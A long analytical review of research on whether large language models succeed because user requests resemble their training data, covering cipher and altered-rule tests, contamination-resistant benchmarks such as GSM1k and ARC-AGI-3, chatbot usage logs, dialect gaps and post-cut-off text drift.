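The main objection to this research is that we may learn little from small models trained on artificial data about models with thousands of times as many parameters, trained on much of the web. The researchers partly agree. Yadlowsky and colleagues write that in natural language it is less clear what would count as a family of tasks or as a combination of two families. They tried to train a version of their model on tokens, as language models are trained, instead of continuous numbers, but could not reduce the loss significantly. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* acknowledges that its strings of letters may not capture the richness and ambiguity of language.

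Model size alone probably doesn't explain these failures. The failures in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* looked similar in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. The reversal curse was as severe in GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters as with 350 million. In some of the experiments with functions, the smallest models were worse at recognising which family a function belonged to. But no larger model in these studies overcame the gap in its training data.

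The objection is harder to answer as it applies to the data. A web corpus contains a huge variety of partly similar tasks, while a generated corpus may contain only two operations or two families of functions. With so little variety, a few special methods can fit the data as well as a general one, so training does not favour the general one. Yadlowsky and colleagues cite work by Raventós and others on linear functions, according to which a model can learn new functions from examples in its prompt only if pretraining included a sufficiently diverse set of them. The results above mostly fit this explanation. Models failed on the fourth combination of two operations but succeeded on long chains of five, and models trained on ordinary English learned constructions they had never seen. The reversal curse is an exception, since GPT-3 had a varied pretraining corpus and still could not reverse the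 new facts.

If generalisation depends mainly on the variety of the training data, the failures of small models trained on narrow data are a poor guide to how often large models fail. A lower failure rate in large models would be good for users, but it would not support the near-i.i.d. claim, because the models would be handling unfamiliar requests with methods learned from varied data, not succeeding because the requests closely match that data.

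## Tests of finished models on altered and new questions

Researchers can also test large commercial models directly, although they usually can't see the training data. If such a model succeeds because requests resemble its training data, its accuracy should fall on tasks that are rare in the corpus, familiar tasks with changed rules, and questions that first appeared after training ended. Unfamiliar questions are often harder too, so a drop in accuracy supports this explanation only if the familiar and unfamiliar versions are about equally difficult.

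### Rare tasks and improbable answers

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The 13-place version, which turned APPLE into NCCYR in the letter-string experiments, is fairly common on the web because forum users hide spoilers with it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, estimate that it is about 60 times as common as the 2-place version. A person who can decode one can decode the other, because the method is the same, but GPT-4 did much better with 13 places than with 2.

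GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. With a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

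The sentence about the apocalypse is wrong but fluent, whereas a person who miscounted letters would probably produce gibberish. McCoy and colleagues had predicted errors of this kind from Bayes' theorem:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well the coded message fits a proposed answer, and the second is how probable that answer is as a piece of text. Only one answer fits a coded message, so the second factor should make no difference. But if a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, several answers seem possible, and the most ordinary sentence has an advantage. (McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the model calculates these factors separately.)

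To test this, they took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled the words to make the sentences even less probable. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences and 13% of the low-probability ones. Both sets used the same cipher, so the rarity of the task can't explain the difference. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the answer was a probable sentence and 53% if it was improbable.

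McCoy and colleagues used prompts that did not ask for intermediate steps, which probably lowered the scores. They claim only that some questions are harder for language models than others, not that models cannot answer the harder ones.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but partly because the tasks had become too easy. o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. On less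 probable sentences, it was better at decoding 13-place shifts than 12-place ones. It also produced far more hidden reasoning for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even where its accuracy was the same.

On the cipher task, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 92% when the answer was one of the most probable sentences to 47% when it was one of the least probable. That gap of 45 percentage points is slightly larger than GPT-4's 38, although o1-preview made far fewer errors at both ends. Training the model to reason made it much more accurate but did not make its accuracy depend less on the probability of the answer.

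Later evidence is more limited. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a single trial with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. It decoded a message correctly, but only after a long chain of reasoning that repeatedly flagged the answer as not making sense in English. It then failed to encode a message with a 3-place shift, even though its intermediate steps were correct. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method for generating prompts that spell out a strategy for a task. These prompts helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones. Llama 3.1 405B improved noticeably, while GPT-4o got worse because it often confused the positions of "s" and "t". The prompts also helped weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini at its low setting. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results do not show how much of the effect remains in the leading models of late 2026.

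### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, kept the method of a task the same but changed its rules. They write the correct output as

y = f_w(x)

where x is the question, f is the task, and w is the set of conditions that people normally take for granted, such as counting in tens. Most tests of generalisation use new values of x. Wu and colleagues changed w and called the results counterfactual tasks. Because the prompt states the new rule, this is a shift from common prompts to rare ones, not a label shift.

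One of their 11 tasks is adding two-digit numbers in other bases. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, so one carries at nine instead of ten, and 27 + 62 = 100. To check that a model understood the instruction, Wu and colleagues also asked which number comes after a given one. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on this check and on addition. The researchers asked it to reason step by step for the sums.

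| Base | Next number | Addition, no examples | Addition, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 was most accurate in base 10 and, without examples, least accurate in bases 9 and 11. Although these are the closest to 10, they are probably rarer in the training data than bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use. Accuracy therefore depended more on how common a base is than on how similar it is to base 10. This means a question can be close to the training data in content but still be unlikely to appear in it.

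Worked examples removed most of the gap. GPT-4 evidently had much of the ability it needed, but a plain instruction did not bring it out. The gains levelled off as the number of examples approached 16, and Wu and colleagues doubt that more examples would close the gap completely.

Other tasks gave similar results. In one, GPT-4 had to predict the output of programs in an invented version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 24.8%, even though it passed 90.9% of simpler checks on the new rule. The other models in the study did worse than GPT-4 with altered rules. GPT-3.5 got 9.8% of the base 9 sums right, and Claude 1.3, an early model from Anthropic, got 0.9%.

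Wu and colleagues do not conclude that the models only recite. Scores on most altered tasks were above chance, and models that did better under the usual rules mostly did better under the altered ones too. They also acknowledge that the two versions may not be equally hard. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average than the same sums in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra symbol. But the web contains some arithmetic in base 9, so accuracy under a rule that never occurred in training might be even lower.

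Two papers from October 2025 report similar weaknesses in newer models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tests how models trained with reinforcement learning answer questions that introduce a rule contrary to fact. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. The paper attributes this to the models reciting what they had memorised instead of applying the new rule. Both models are small, and larger ones may be more flexible.

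*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tests stronger reasoning models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Both were nearly perfect at predicting what a program does after a change to it, but scored less than half on questions that the paper calls truly counterfactual. These require a model to work out an unobserved value from what the program did, then determine what would have happened otherwise. The extra step makes the questions harder as well as less familiar, so the drop is weaker evidence about the effect of distance from the training data than the base 9 result is.

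### New questions of a familiar kind

A milder test keeps the task and its rules and replaces only the questions. GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, has been public since 2021, so models may have trained on its answers. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write a matching set of 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The researchers kept the set private to stop models from training on it.

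The researchers took care to match the difficulty of GSM1k to that of GSM8K. Other people solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded problems where the answers disagreed. They then chose problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. When 19 annotators tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

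Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on them at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, did about as well on both sets. Even the models with large drops had learned more than the answers to the old problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

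Zhang and colleagues found that models with larger drops tended to give the GSM8K test questions a higher probability, as would be expected if they had been trained on those questions. But the rank correlation was only 0.36, and some models did not fit the pattern. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but showed hardly any drop. A version of Mistral trained to reason about mathematics had one of the largest drops but gave the test questions a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its developers may have passed on information about correct solutions indirectly, through the system that scored its reasoning during training.

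The leading models' scores probably held steady either because their developers removed test questions from the training data more carefully or because the models learned to solve such problems in general. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data carefully for just one model.

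This result is compatible with the near-i.i.d. claim. GSM1k is almost a fresh sample from the same distribution as GSM8K, and a corpus that includes much of the web contains many school mathematics problems. The leading models did not depend on having seen the particular questions, but the new ones were still similar to their training data.

Zhang and colleagues tested the commercial models between April and July 2024, when the top models already scored above 95% on GSM8K. The comparison would be much less informative with 2026 models, because they would score nearly perfectly on both sets, leaving little room for a drop.

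### Programming problems from before and after training

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported strong results on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and said there was no contamination. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) recount in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that a Twitter post then showed GPT-4 had solved 10 out of 10 problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones.

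Memorisation is the obvious explanation, since people publish solutions to competition problems soon after a contest. But this was an informal test on very few problems, and nobody matched the difficulty of the old and new ones as carefully as in GSM1k. On GSM1k, by contrast, GPT models did about as well on new school problems as on old ones. Most school problems can be solved with the same few methods, while a competition problem often needs its own idea, so having seen the exact problem helps much more in competitions. A model can therefore pass a test with new questions in one subject and fail a similar test in another.

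The case is out of date as evidence of what current models can do. Two benchmarks from 2026 go further than replacing the questions. One uses unfamiliar games, and the other uses unsolved mathematical problems.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it in March, a system has to explore each environment, work out its mechanics and goal, and plan accordingly. A system scores higher the fewer actions it takes compared with people. At release, the leading models all scored less than 1%.

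In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. A harness is the program that shows the game to the model, passes on its actions and determines what it can remember. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000.

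Only the Standard scores are comparable across models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored using the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large gain on a benchmark where all models scored close to zero six months earlier.

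The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect, found in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings were retained reasoning and condensed conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's. A model may therefore score low on an unfamiliar test because it lost track of what it had already worked out, rather than because it failed to generalise.

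ARC Prize also reports that Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules in its own shorthand, and that on 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person tested. This looks like learning a new environment rather than recalling a familiar one. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the result a step change in the ability to solve novel environments.

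It is less certain how new the environments were to Astra. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even carefully made collections of fixed puzzles can lose their value once developers create training data aimed at them, as happened with earlier versions of the benchmark. Interactive games should be harder to prepare for, but developers have known the format since March and could train models on similar games.

### Problems that nobody has solved

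An answer can't be in the training data if nobody has found it yet. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester tracks on a public website. A problem listed there as open may still have a forgotten solution. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had only found published solutions he had not known about.

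Claims from 2026 are better supported. In August, OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results from Astra, which it had not yet released. They include solutions to three Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine. The proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. As SiliconANGLE notes, mathematicians still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem, and none of the ten results had been peer reviewed at the time.

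Announcements like this do not show how often a model fails. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore uses a fixed list of 68 problems, which Bloom selected from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Epoch AI (2026), the research organisation that runs the benchmark, allows one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. In the first evaluation of five AI systems, Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

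By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, including some solved outside the official tests. Epoch AI reports that the latest published knowledge cut-off among the models it had evaluated was June 2026, before any of these solutions existed. If the published dates are right, none of these models could have learned a solution in training.

Astra's 3% success rate may reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than their distance from its training data. Mathematicians had also failed to solve them, and Bloom chose them partly because they were difficult. Unlike the sums in base 9, these problems have no familiar version of equal difficulty for comparison. Astra's two successes are more informative than its 66 failures, because it must have produced proofs that were not in its corpus. However, the corpus contains many proofs of related results, so it is unclear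 how far Astra had to go beyond the methods in the corpus.

### What a high score on a new test shows

Astra may have done well on ARC-AGI-3 because it can learn many kinds of unfamiliar environment, or because its training included many similar games. In the second case, the test games would be new examples of a familiar kind, like the questions in GSM1k. Semantic duplicates and practice on a test's format can raise scores in the same way, and the Skill-Mix researchers held back most of their skills and topics to prevent this.

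Models from before the benchmark's release scored almost nothing, and the large gains came once developers had seen the format. Training for the test would produce this pattern, but general progress over the same months would look similar. OpenAI's experiment with two settings also shows that some of the early failures had to do with memory. Strong results on a new kind of test would be better evidence of wide generalisation if the developer had finished the model before the test was announced.

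Searching the training data could help to distinguish between the explanations, but outsiders can rarely do this. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. Only nine had given enough information about how much their training data overlapped with public tests. Four had released the data, and five had published an analysis or a description of their filtering. The researchers did not judge the quality of these methods, but they call them inconsistent, opaque and often incomplete.

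Researchers can look for test questions in a model's training data without access to that data, but the methods are unreliable. One method checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to test questions in their published order than in other orders, since it could only have learned that order from the published file. This works only if the file appeared often enough in the training data, and a developer could train a model not to reveal what was in that data. Private test sets make leaks less likely, but the public then has to trust the organisation that holds them. New questions lose their advantage when developers train the next model on more recent data.

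### Why one test is not enough

A defender of the near-i.i.d. claim might argue that separate tests of generalisation are unnecessary because performance on familiar data predicts performance elsewhere. Research on images gives this some support. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on photographs of objects, satellite pictures and wildlife images. Models that were more accurate on data like their training data were usually more accurate under a distribution shift too. The relation was weaker in some cases, such as certain artificial distortions of images and the classification of tissue samples.

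The study by Boglioni and colleagues, which found no overall trend across o.o.d. test sets, asks what is left after removing this common factor. They fine-tuned models on MNLI or on SNLI, a similar collection of inference examples, and tested them at several points during training on seven other data sets. For each of these data sets, they predicted the o.o.d. score from the in-distribution score at the same point and calculated the difference:

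e = actual o.o.d. score − predicted o.o.d. score

A positive e means that the model generalised better to that data set than expected from its in-distribution score. The correlations between these values varied from model to model, and larger models did not show a more consistent pattern.

The raw scores also depend heavily on the choice of test. The table gives results for the largest model of each family after fine-tuning on 128 examples from SNLI, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 50%.

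| Model | SNLI | MNLI | SciTail | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 96.1% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 58.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 69.6% |

Which model appears to generalise better depends on the data set. OPT did better than OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail, which consists of science questions, but OLMo2 did better by 20 points on PAWS, which contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words. On MNLI there was hardly any difference. At least one model did well on each data set, and every model did badly on at least one.

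Boglioni and colleagues studied only language inference and no models much larger than 30 billion parameters. They also could not establish whether the models' pretraining data included the test sets. Their attempts to detect this were mostly inconclusive, and searching OLMo2's public training data was harder than they had expected. The results may differ for the much larger models of 2026.

There is no evidence yet that scale makes models generalise equally well across tasks. On the two newest benchmarks, Astra solved nearly all the games with a suitable harness but only two of the 68 Erdős problems. A company cannot predict from either score how well the model will handle its customers' letters.

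## How close real use is to the training data

Benchmarks are a poor guide to what people do with a model. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares tests of "general" ability to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to show everything in the whole wide world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Any benchmark is a finite collection that somebody chose, so even a perfect score leaves everything outside it untested. The near-i.i.d. claim is about use outside benchmarks, and the best place to start is with records of what people ask models.

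### What people ask ChatGPT for

The largest study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), comes from OpenAI and academic economists. It sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. No researcher read the messages. A program removed personal details, and a language model then sorted each message by topic, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Some messages make no sense without that context. In the paper's example, a user writes "10 more" after asking for three cultural activities to do with teenagers.

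| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (tutoring, how-to advice, ideas) | 29% | 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Technical help (programming, calculation) | 12% | 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% |

A web corpus looks likely to cover much of this use well. Users ask for tutoring or teaching in about 10% of messages and for how-to advice in 8.5%, and the web is full of explanations and instructions. But in about two thirds of writing requests, users ask the model to edit, summarise or translate text that they supply. These requests make up roughly one message in six, and the supplied text is often private material outside any public corpus.

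The categories are too broad to show how close real use is to the training data. "Seeking information" includes asking for the Boston Marathon qualifying times, which thousands of pages list, and would also include a question about an obscure by-law. The study's finest classification has 333 categories, but measuring coverage would require categories so narrow that requests in the same category are roughly semantic duplicates.

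The table also shows that use can change quickly. In one year, writing lost a third of its share and technical help lost more than half. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that some programming moved to tools outside ChatGPT. Their sample excludes those tools, business accounts and users who were not logged in. Only 4.2% of the messages concern programming, compared with 33% of work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude in an earlier study that they cite. *ShareChat* (2025) compares five chatbot platforms and finds that people match their requests to what they think each platform is good at. "Most uses" therefore means something different for each product.

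For a smaller study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. Between 55% and 64% of the conversations in each country were personal. When the researchers grouped conversations without fixed categories, they found uses that don't show up in OpenAI's categories, such as Urdu–English translation in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. Over three years, the share of conversations in which users mainly express themselves, instead of asking for information or a task, rose from a few percent to about a fifth or more. The participants do paid tasks online and two thirds are men, so they don't represent their countries, but their histories show that people in different places can make quite different distributions of requests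 to the same product.

### Looking for requests in a corpus

OpenAI could search its training data for the requests it receives, but outsiders need public logs of conversations. The best known is WildChat, introduced in *WildChat* (2024) with 1 million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. A later release runs to July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026).

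People whose chats appear in public logs are not typical users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users are overrepresented in WildChat. *How2Everything* (2026) applied the same classifier to WildChat and another public log, and found that requests for data analysis made up 1.9% of one and 5.2% of the other. In OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, they made up 0.4%.

*Consent in Crisis* (2024) comes closest to comparing real use with training data directly. It labels the largest websites in C4, a public web corpus, by the services they provide, and uses GPT-4o to sort 1,000 WildChat conversations under a version of the same scheme. In over 30% of the conversations, users asked for creative writing or role-play, which is poorly represented on those sites. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the text from the largest websites, but fewer than 1% of requests were about news.

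The second mismatch is less serious than it sounds. The same paper estimates that news sites supply only about 11.5% of the text in the whole of C4, because the largest websites differ from the rest. Too much news also does no harm to someone who asks for a poem, except by taking up space in the corpus. A shortage of the kind of text users ask for matters more. Sexual role-play made up 12% of the WildChat conversations, while sites with sensitive content supply an estimated 0.8% of C4, with a wide margin of error. If those figures describe the same kind of text, the density ratio must reach at least 15 for some inputs (12 / 0.8).

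That is only a lower limit, since the ratio for particular prompts can be far higher than for a whole category. It also reflects WildChat as much as ChatGPT. In the OpenAI study, games and role-play of all kinds account for 0.4% of messages. *Consent in Crisis* acknowledges that the users it studied may be unusual, and that information from a news site could help a model with a request that was not labelled as news.

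Comparing the texts themselves would be more informative, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) has a usable method. It embeds 10,000 random training documents and a set of prompts, then measures how similar each prompt is to its nearest document. It does the same for sentences from other training documents, which gives a reference point for in-distribution text. With one of the embedding models, these sentences had an average similarity of only 0.49 to 0.57, so a prompt that scored 0.5 would look remote without the reference point. The specific prompts scored higher than the generic ones but lower than the training sentences. However, the prompts were written for a study of memorisation, so their scores are not evidence about ordinary requests.

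No published study seems to have taken a representative sample of requests and searched for their equivalents in the training corpus of the model that answered them. A first attempt is possible because WildChat and the Olmo training data are both public. But developers often reuse logged prompts for post-training, so a fair test would need requests made after the model's training cut-off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) assumes for a proof that training dialogues and user prompts come from the same distribution. It calls this unrealistic and says that error rates may be even higher when the assumption does not hold.

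There is more evidence about how much models' answers overlap with web text. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) searched 10 terabytes of web text for passages from models' output. On their own prompts, between 7% and 15% of a model's text was in strings of at least 50 characters that also occur on the web. They found similar rates in over 70,000 real conversations from WildChat and another log. The rate depended on the task. It averaged over 27% for encyclopedia-style articles, while at least half of the short stories contained no such string. In generated news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before the model's training cut-off as for later ones.

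So models reuse existing wording more for some tasks than for others. As with the n-gram counts, though, new wording doesn't mean that a request was unfamiliar.

### New domains and new users

Before chatbots, researchers studied shifts between domains, such as from film reviews to product reviews. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested models on seven data sets with realistic shifts. Pretrained transformers such as BERT lost much less accuracy than older kinds of model. More varied pretraining data also helped, but larger models were not necessarily more robust. These results are early support for part of the near-i.i.d. claim, because broad pretraining reduced the accuracy lost when the domain changed.

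Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that many such tests had been too easy. They built BOSS, a benchmark of 20 data sets for five tasks, and chose data sets that made the shifts clear and difficult. Small models fine-tuned on a domain beat large language models within it when there were enough training examples, but large models with a few examples in the prompt did better outside it. Both still had trouble with the tasks. A company might therefore have preferred a small model in 2023 for a steady stream of similar forms, and a large one for unpredictable mail.

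Unlike those two studies, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used prompts from real users in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They divided the WildChat prompts by month, type of user and location, then fine-tuned open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one group's prompts and the answers OpenAI's models had given. They compared each model with an "oracle", a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the group that supplied the test prompts. GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

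The researchers used several scores to measure the distance between two groups of prompts. One of them, MAUVE, is close to 1 when two collections of text are alike and close to 0 when they have little in common. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other. The table gives averages over three models.

| The test prompts come from | MAUVE | Shifted model loses | Shifted model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
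| A later month | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| A different type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| A different place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Seegmiller and Preum conclude that instruction-following ability does not transfer well between groups of users. The results for the shift in time hardly support this, since the shifted model won nearly as often as it lost. The results in the other two rows are too lopsided to be explained by distance from the training prompts alone. Prompts from another type of user were closer to the training prompts than those from a later month, yet the models lost twice as often.

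The study's design may partly explain these results. In the comparison over time, the oracle was trained on the same earlier months as the other model plus the later ones, so the two learned from similar material, whereas in the other comparisons their data come from separate groups. Heavy users also send the same template repeatedly, so the training data for a group's oracle can include near-copies of the test prompts. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) uses the same logs but avoids this problem by keeping all of a user's conversations in one part of the split. The comparison by location is also imperfect, because it was meant to use only English prompts but one of the examples from Paris is in French.

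A loss also means only that the judge preferred the other answer, possibly because of its length or format. The headline "73% average loss" is the share of comparisons lost and doesn't measure how many answers became useless.

The perplexity results bear more directly on the near-i.i.d. claim. Perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability, differed much less from the random baseline than the other scores did. The researchers suspect that pretraining on so much text had already made the prompts from other groups fairly easy for the models to predict. If they are right, the pretraining corpus covered the requests reasonably well, and the difference lay in how users wanted them answered. The models had only a few thousand examples to learn those preferences from. The leading models of 2026 have far more post-training, so the loss rates probably don't apply to them.

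### English dialects and other languages

The claim is about English, so it leaves out a large part of actual use. Only about half of the conversations in the first WildChat release are in English, and ChatGPT has recently grown fastest in low- and middle-income countries.

The gap between languages has narrowed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, machine-translated into other languages. GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English, 73.2% in Bengali and 62.0% in Telugu. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses human translations and gives scores of about 90% in French, 89% in Bengali and 81% in Yoruba, a West African language with little text on the web. Better translations may account for some of the improvement in Bengali.

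The remaining gap is also larger than it looks, because scores near the top of an exam have little room to differ. GPT-5 got about 19% of the questions wrong in Yoruba, nearly twice the 10% it got wrong in French. Choosing among four options is also easier than writing a good letter, so a model could close the gap on the exam and still write awkward Yoruba.

English varies by dialect. For *One Language, Many Gaps*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired speakers of African American Vernacular English to rewrite more than 1,200 questions from seven reasoning benchmarks, including GSM8K, without changing the mathematics or logic. Almost all the models they tested, including GPT and Claude models, did worse on the rewritten questions.

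This is almost purely covariate shift. It is also a problem for the near-i.i.d. claim, because millions of people speak this dialect and the web contains a good deal of it, though much less school mathematics written in it. Training had covered the dialect and this kind of problem separately, but the models were still less accurate when the two were combined. The tests are from 2024, and stronger models may have closed some of the gap, just as they have narrowed the gaps between languages.

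### After the training cut-off

People keep using a language model after the date its training data end, so their requests can differ from what it was trained on. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in programs that forecast electricity demand, which go wrong when the climate changes or households adopt renewable energy.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how well language models predict text written after their training data. They trained one model on text from before the test period and another on text that included that period, then compared how well the two predicted new documents. The model trained only on earlier text did worse, and the gap grew as the documents got more recent. Using a larger model did not solve the problem.

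Developers now have two main remedies for gaps in the training data. With retrieval, a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. With a long context, the user can paste in a whole report. Both can supply a new fact, though retrieval works only if the model searches when it needs to and the search finds the right page. These tools can also lead people to make more requests that depend on recent events. *Search Arena* (2025) compares users of search-enabled models with users of ordinary chatbots and finds that those with search are more likely to ask for real-time information.

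The model still has to read the new document. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested this with Wikipedia passages in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*. Because people constantly edit Wikipedia, they could collect earlier and later versions of a passage that still contained the answer to a given question. They measured how similar each version was to the text of the same article in a model's training data, then gave each version and the question to eight small open models.

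Accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 got 71.1% right with the most similar passages and 12.5% with some of the least similar. People's accuracy did not consistently fall across the same range, so the edits probably had not simply ruined the passages.

But 12.5% is strangely low for yes-or-no questions, since random guessing would score about 50%. The researchers had removed every question that a model could answer correctly without the passage. This is sensible for most data sets, but when there are only two possible answers, it leaves the questions where the model's first guess is wrong. A model that ignores the passage and repeats its guess would then score close to zero. So the low score may mean that the models fell back on their guesses when a passage looked unfamiliar. That would still be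 a failure to use the passage, but a more specific one than being unable to read it.

The decline was much weaker on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several passages. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, and current leading models may read new text far more reliably. Still, the experiment shows that a model can answer wrongly even when the right document is in the prompt.

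### A model in a user's hands

Users may not get the right answer from a model even when the model can produce it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised study with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read about a medical situation, such as a sudden severe headache, then named conditions that might explain it and chose what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever source they liked.

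| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Participants who used a model did no better than the control group. Many gave the model only some of the symptoms, and even when it suggested a relevant condition, they often left that condition out of their final answer. Simulations in which a language model played the patient did not predict how the real participants would do.

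This is a distribution shift in one sense, because a doctor's complete description and a worried person's two lines are different inputs. But the short message may well be closer to the training data, since health forums are full of such messages. The model can recognise the kind of message and still lack a symptom that the user left out. Getting that symptom would take a follow-up question. The user would then have to pick the right suggestion from the reply, and closeness to the training data doesn't help with that.

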